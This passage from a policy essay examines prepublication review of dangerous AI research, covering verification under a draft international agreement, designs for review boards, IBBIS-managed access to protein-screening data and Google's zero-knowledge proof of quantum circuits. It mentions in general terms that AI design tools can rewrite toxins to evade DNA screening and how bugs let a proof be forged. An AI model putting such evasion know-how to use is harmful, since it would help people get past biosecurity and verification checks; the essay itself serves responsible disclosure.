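The draft agreement relies mainly on people with inside knowledge. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to know a good share of them.

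Inspectors could also demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. Each of these inspections would need consensus on the agreement's executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Under the draft, either country could apparently veto an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on its intelligence services.

Scher's 2026 paper on verification lists 28 ways to check compliance, grouped by target and roughly ranked within each group. Prepublication review comes eighth of the 12 measures for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. It would stop an honest laboratory from publishing banned work by mistake, but a secret project would never submit a paper. Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects, and automated checks of code the best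 way to monitor declared organisations.

One of the 28 measures would catch people using a forbidden method even if they never wrote about it. Inspectors at large data centres would check the code for each training run for previously undisclosed methods. A group could still invent a method on a few hidden processors, but would risk exposure when it tried to use it at scale.

It therefore matters how much a group can do on a few processors. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed no more computing capacity than eight H100s, a widely used AI processor. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. That would be enough to develop roughly half of such innovations. Ideas whose benefits grow with scale would be harder to prove on so few processors.

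Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and expects it to get worse as AI takes over research. A secret project would then need processors but few human experts, so it would have fewer potential whistleblowers. Making the research illegal might still help a great deal. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Scher also warns that governments could misuse these tools for surveillance, political repression and suppressing legitimate research.

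### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues largely accept the obvious objection to any national rule, that everyone else would carry on. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped without enforcing the ban elsewhere, the next country would probably need a couple of years.

Under the draft agreement, members would put pressure on non-members by refusing to sell them AI chips, and could then impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft permits sabotage by cyberattack and military strikes on data centres. Such threats might deter a small state, but carrying them out against a nuclear power could start the kind of catastrophe the agreement is meant to prevent.

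Prepublication review doesn't need every rival to join, because each one that does can lengthen the delay even if others stay outside. Which rivals join matters more than how many, since a single outsider close to finding the same result could undo most of the gain. At present, the most likely outsiders are the Chinese developers that publish their training recipes.

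## How a workable review could be designed

Anyone designing a review has to decide who submits papers, who judges them, how long the judges have, how an author can appeal and what the public learns about refusals. Three designs differ on these points.

In the broadest design, conferences or arXiv would check every paper, perhaps through the separate risk review that Partnership on AI recommended in 2021.

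In another design, each leading company would run its own board. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, propose a "catastrophic risk review board" with at least one member each from the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read a paper's abstract, skim the relevant parts and exempt it if they saw nothing worrying. Otherwise they would read it in full and, within about two weeks, advise the company's leaders to publish it, remove parts of it or withhold it.

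In the narrowest design, a government body would review only research on a short list of topics. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (*Science*, 2026) proposes a similar approach for biology, which would restrict a narrow set of pathogen data, keep almost everything else open and reassess the restrictions regularly. A list for machine learning might start with training methods that need many times less computation and attacks on widely used encryption.

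None of these proposals covers all five points, so the table adds parts of Navaie's procedure, the sixty-day limit from Adleman's grant, and an appeal committee like the 1981 one, but with a majority of members from outside government.

| | Conferences or arXiv | Boards inside leading companies | Government body with a short list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who submits | Every author | Staff of the companies that take part | Anyone whose work is on a listed topic |
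| Who judges | A standing panel, after a quick first sort | Company safety staff and outside members | Agency specialists and outside advisers |
| Time limit | Four months, the length of a conference review | Two weeks | Sixty days |
| Appeal | A new panel | A new committee, at least half of it new members | An outside committee, then a court |
| What the public learns | A log entry for each refusal | The number of papers held, with details once a hold ends | A yearly count for each topic |

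In all three, an author could publish if the judges missed the deadline.

The last row is a compromise. The public log entries that Navaie wants could point competitors towards a new training method. Publishing only a count avoids this, but makes refusals harder to contest. Navaie allows challenges on three grounds: that the restriction is too broad or poorly justified, that the committee was not independent enough, or that the hold has continued past its review date. An outsider who sees only a number cannot argue any of these, so someone independent would have to read the full log and have the right to bring a challenge.

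### How much work each design involves

In the earlier false-alarm example, a first sort wrongly flags 5% of the field's papers, so about 1,500 a year need a proper review. If each review takes 20 hours of expert time, shared among people who read the paper, check the authors' previous work, run a small test and fill in Navaie's form, the total is 30,000 hours a year. At 1,700 working hours each, the panel needs about 18 full-time reviewers, not counting appeals.

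Appeals would add little to the workload. If the panel held back 100 papers, half the authors appealed, and three new people spent 20 hours each on every appeal, the appeals would take 3,000 hours, which is less than two full-time reviewers work in a year.

Conference deadlines would be a bigger problem, because the papers arrive all at once. If 5 per cent of the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 were flagged, reviewing those 1,080 or so papers at 20 hours each would take about 21,600 hours. Finishing in two weeks would take 270 specialists working full time. About 40 could do it in four months, but flagged papers would have to stay off arXiv all summer, and many authors would post theirs anyway.

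The company boards would have far less to do. In the earlier example, they would receive about 41 flagged papers a year. At 20 hours each, that is 820 hours, or about half of one person's working year. Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to reach full review at the publication rates of the time. OpenAI's website listed 18 publications for 2022.

Company review boards look like the most practical design for capability research because their members can see how a method performs at full scale, and few additional people learn about it. A government list suits code-breaking better because the subject is easier to define and the government has its own experts. Conferences are poorly placed to run either kind of review, but they could ask authors to fill in a risk questionnaire.

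The large companies already withhold much of their capability research, so a review board might stop very little that would otherwise be published. It could be more useful for getting harmless papers and safety findings released. It would need real authority to do that, but Wasil and colleagues let each company decide whether its board's rulings are binding.

### Finding reviewers without a stake

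The people who know most about training large models mostly work for the companies that a review would cover. Outside experts would find training methods harder to judge than cryptography. The 21 cryptographers who advise on AI discoveries could judge Anthropic's lattice results on paper, but a professor with eight processors cannot easily judge how a training method will behave on 10,000.

Outside reviewers could come from universities, government testing institutes such as Britain's AISI, and former company staff. Researchers on paid leave between jobs, like some who have left Google DeepMind, would be well informed, but they would take what they had read to a competitor when the leave ended.

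Each kind of reviewer has a different conflict of interest:

- **Company staff** may fear for their careers. Wasil and colleagues warn that a member who knows the leadership is excited about a paper may expect retaliation for advising against it.
- **Staff of competitors** could block a good paper or copy it. They could still help to design the tests, since that doesn't require seeing the method.
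- **Academics** may depend on a company for grants or computing power. A common fund could pay them for fixed terms, and an administrator could choose each panel by lot from those with no recent tie to the author's employer.
- **Government reviewers** may want to use the result themselves, as the NSA might with an attack on encryption.

Both published procedures are rather weak on outside involvement. The board that Wasil and colleagues propose can involve outsiders "when relevant", which lets the company decide when that is. Navaie lets an internal safety team replace the outside expert when the knowledge is proprietary, as a new training method nearly always is. Navaie still requires a named outsider for claims that a method reduces catastrophic risk, but capability papers rarely make such claims. A review of capability papers would therefore need its own rule requiring at least one outsider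 on every panel.

With Navaie's signed log entries, committee members have a reason to take care and a challenger knows whom to argue with, but a spy can also learn who has read the secret. A review of capability research could publish the names of everyone in the reviewer pool but not disclose who judged a particular paper until the hold on it ends.

### Deciding whether to hold a paper

Wasil and colleagues provide a questionnaire for deciding whether to publish. Its best question is how the company would react if another group released the work and the company didn't already have it, including whether it would find powerful AI easier to build or feel pressure to move faster. Researchers can answer this from their own plans, without predicting how the whole world will use a method. If a company would rebuild its next training run around the halving method, its competitors would too.

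A group can publish a withheld result later but can never take back a published one. Reviewers who are unsure therefore have reason to ask for a short delay, but not an open-ended one, because the harm to other researchers grows with every month.

Instead of publishing or withholding the whole paper, reviewers can also split it. Two recent cases show how well that works.

### Tiered access to protein-design data

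Companies that make DNA to order screen requests to keep dangerous DNA from people who might misuse it, mainly by looking for similarity to known toxins and pathogens. AI design tools can rewrite a protein such as ricin, a poison, so that its sequence looks different but the protein may still work. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that screening software could not reliably detect these rewritten versions.

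The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, they worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and others to develop fixes, and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. They then had to decide how much to publish. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts gave conflicting advice. Some urged full openness so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others urged restraint.

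*Science* published *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* in October 2025. The paper's sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that handles access to them.

1. A researcher applies with proof of identity, an affiliation and a planned use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project.
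3. IBBIS releases material according to its level of hazard. The levels run from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
4. The researcher first signs an agreement that includes a promise not to pass the material on.

The arrangement also allows for declassification when the risk falls, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. This is unusually careful planning for a serious problem, since a restriction can remain in place after the people who know why it exists have gone.

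Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues used the same system this July for a second paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). They cut the DNA for 5,505 rewritten and original proteins into short pieces, as a criminal might to avoid detection, and ran the pieces through four screening tools that already had the fixes. Two of the tools could reliably detect pieces as short as 50 letters of DNA, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Readers can see these results but have to apply to IBBIS for the supplementary data.

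So the system has remained in use after its first paper. It is less clear how well it serves outsiders, because many of the same people wrote both papers and one of them works at IBBIS. A committee could easily favour applicants from famous universities. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) recommends basing tiers of access on each tool's risk and balancing security against fair access.

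### Google's proof without the circuits

In March 2026 Google wanted people to believe a result without learning how to reproduce it. The result concerned Shor's algorithm, which a large quantum computer could use to break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin and many other systems. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two less demanding ways to run the algorithm. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could finish in minutes on certain hardware. Earlier estimates had required nearly 20 times as many physical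 qubits.

Defenders needed these figures to plan their move to post-quantum encryption. But an unproven claim might have been wrong and might have needlessly shaken confidence in cryptocurrencies. Google therefore withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations, and published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. It consulted the US government first, and in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) urged other teams to do the same.

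The security company Trail of Bits explains the proof in *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026).

1. Google wrote a public program that simulates a circuit and counts its qubits and gates.
2. It gave the program a secret circuit for adding two points on the elliptic curve, a step that Shor's algorithm repeats many times.
3. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 random inputs. It would have stopped with an error if any answer had been wrong or the circuit had exceeded the stated limits.
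4. Other software produced a short proof that the program had finished without an error. Anyone can check this proof, and it reveals nothing more about the circuit.

A circuit that failed on one input in 1,000 would pass all 9,024 tests with probability 0.999^9,024, or about 1 in 8,000. In the version with fewer qubits, one addition takes up to 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and looking up stored values takes about 0.2 million more. The whole algorithm needs 28 additions, so the total is

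28 × (2.7 million + 0.2 million) ≈ 81 million

which is within the limit of 90 million.

In April, Trail of Bits forged a proof that appeared to beat Google's. It had found two bugs in Google's program. An invalid operation code made the program carry out a Toffoli gate without counting it, and naming the same qubit as both input and output reset that qubit to zero, which a real quantum computer cannot do in that way. The forged proof passed Google's checks while reporting no Toffoli gates, although the circuit behind it used almost six million. Google fixed the bugs, and its own results still stood, but readers who trusted the original proof had been relying on faulty software as well as mathematics.

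The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published circuits with about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer Toffoli gates, along with the code, in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement, was not surprised. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) explains that the team had published a space-saving way to multiply numbers four months before the proof, in a paper about a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read that paper with the elliptic-curve problem in mind could work out the main idea.

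Gidney now thinks proofs of this kind are the wrong strategy because they attract attention and reveal both that a solution exists and whom criminals could threaten for it. Google's paper also led directly to a public contest to improve the same circuits (*ECDSA.Fail*, 2026). Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

The timing supports part of this. Gidney had the improvement by about mid-2025, and nobody published a match while Google said nothing, but one appeared within two months of the announcement. However, the revealing paper on multiplication came out only in late 2025, so the announcement may not fully explain the match. The proof also did some good by giving defenders a credible estimate at once. The most useful lesson for a reviewer is to read the authors' earlier papers before deciding what to withhold.

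### What suits an algorithmic insight

IBBIS can restrict access to sequences and software because readers can understand the Microsoft paper without them. The idea behind the halving method isn't a file that can be withheld, so managed access would mean telling more people and trusting them not to repeat it. If each person has a 1% yearly risk of leaking a secret, as assumed earlier, sharing one that 20 people know with 50 vetted researchers lowers its chance of lasting a year from 82% to 49%. Managed access still makes sense for the code and settings that make an idea work at scale, but not for the idea itself.

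A zero-knowledge proof would be no easier. Google's program simulated about 17 million operations on each of 9,024 inputs, or about 150 billion in total. Even a very small training experiment might use 10^17 operations. The two kinds of operation differ, but on this crude comparison the experiment is more than 600,000 times as large, and producing a proof takes far more computation than running the program. A trusted laboratory could instead check the method by running it. A proof would also be less useful here than it was for Google, which needed to convince defenders, because hardly anyone could protect themselves better by knowing that training costs had halved.

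Responsive release, as Wasil and colleagues call it, is a better fit. The researchers write and date the paper, then store it in an encrypted private archive with a statement of why they held it back. They publish when another team publishes much the same finding, or after a set time if nobody does. The hold therefore ends once it is no longer useful, and the recorded date lets the researchers prove that they were first.

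Robert Hooke did something similar in the 1670s, when he published his law of springs as an anagram of the Latin for "as the extension, so the force." Today an author can publish a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the paper's file. The paper cannot be recovered from the hash, but once the file is released, anyone can check that the two match. The author should first add some random characters to the file so that competitors cannot test guesses against the hash.

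Wasil and colleagues admit that the discoverers would probably share the credit with whoever published first, and that someone would have to decide which findings are similar enough to share credit. They suggest exempting papers whose value to safety outweighs the danger. Junior researchers would still suffer, because an employer can't read a sealed paper. A board could help by writing them references confirming the quality of their work.

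### Review before a large training run

The end of a project is a poor time to start reviewing company research, because hundreds of people may already know the method and the company may never have meant to publish it. Wasil and colleagues encourage researchers to approach the board early, particularly before a large training run.

At that point the company has a promising method and results from small tests, and perhaps 20 people know about it. The board can limit who learns the details, ask for tests at several sizes, ask for a safety test before the run starts, or advise against the run. Unlike a review of the paper, a review at this stage can change what the company does with its own method. There are also far fewer large runs than papers, and a company cannot easily hide a large run from its own safety staff.

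However, delay would cost more. Keeping 10,000 processors idle for two weeks at $2 an hour each would waste about $6.7 million, so the board would have to do its review while engineers were still preparing the run. The board would also have less information, since small tests would not have revealed the value of the Chinchilla rule, just as the mousepox proposal gave no sign of the danger in its results.

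It would probably be better for the board to review the work both before and after the run. Before the run, it would decide who may know the method and whether the company may publish it if it works as expected. Afterwards, it would compare the saving with the forecast and reopen the decision only if the result was a surprise. This second review should take days rather than weeks. A university group that posts a method after a few small experiments never reaches the first review, so reviewing the paper is the only chance to check its work.
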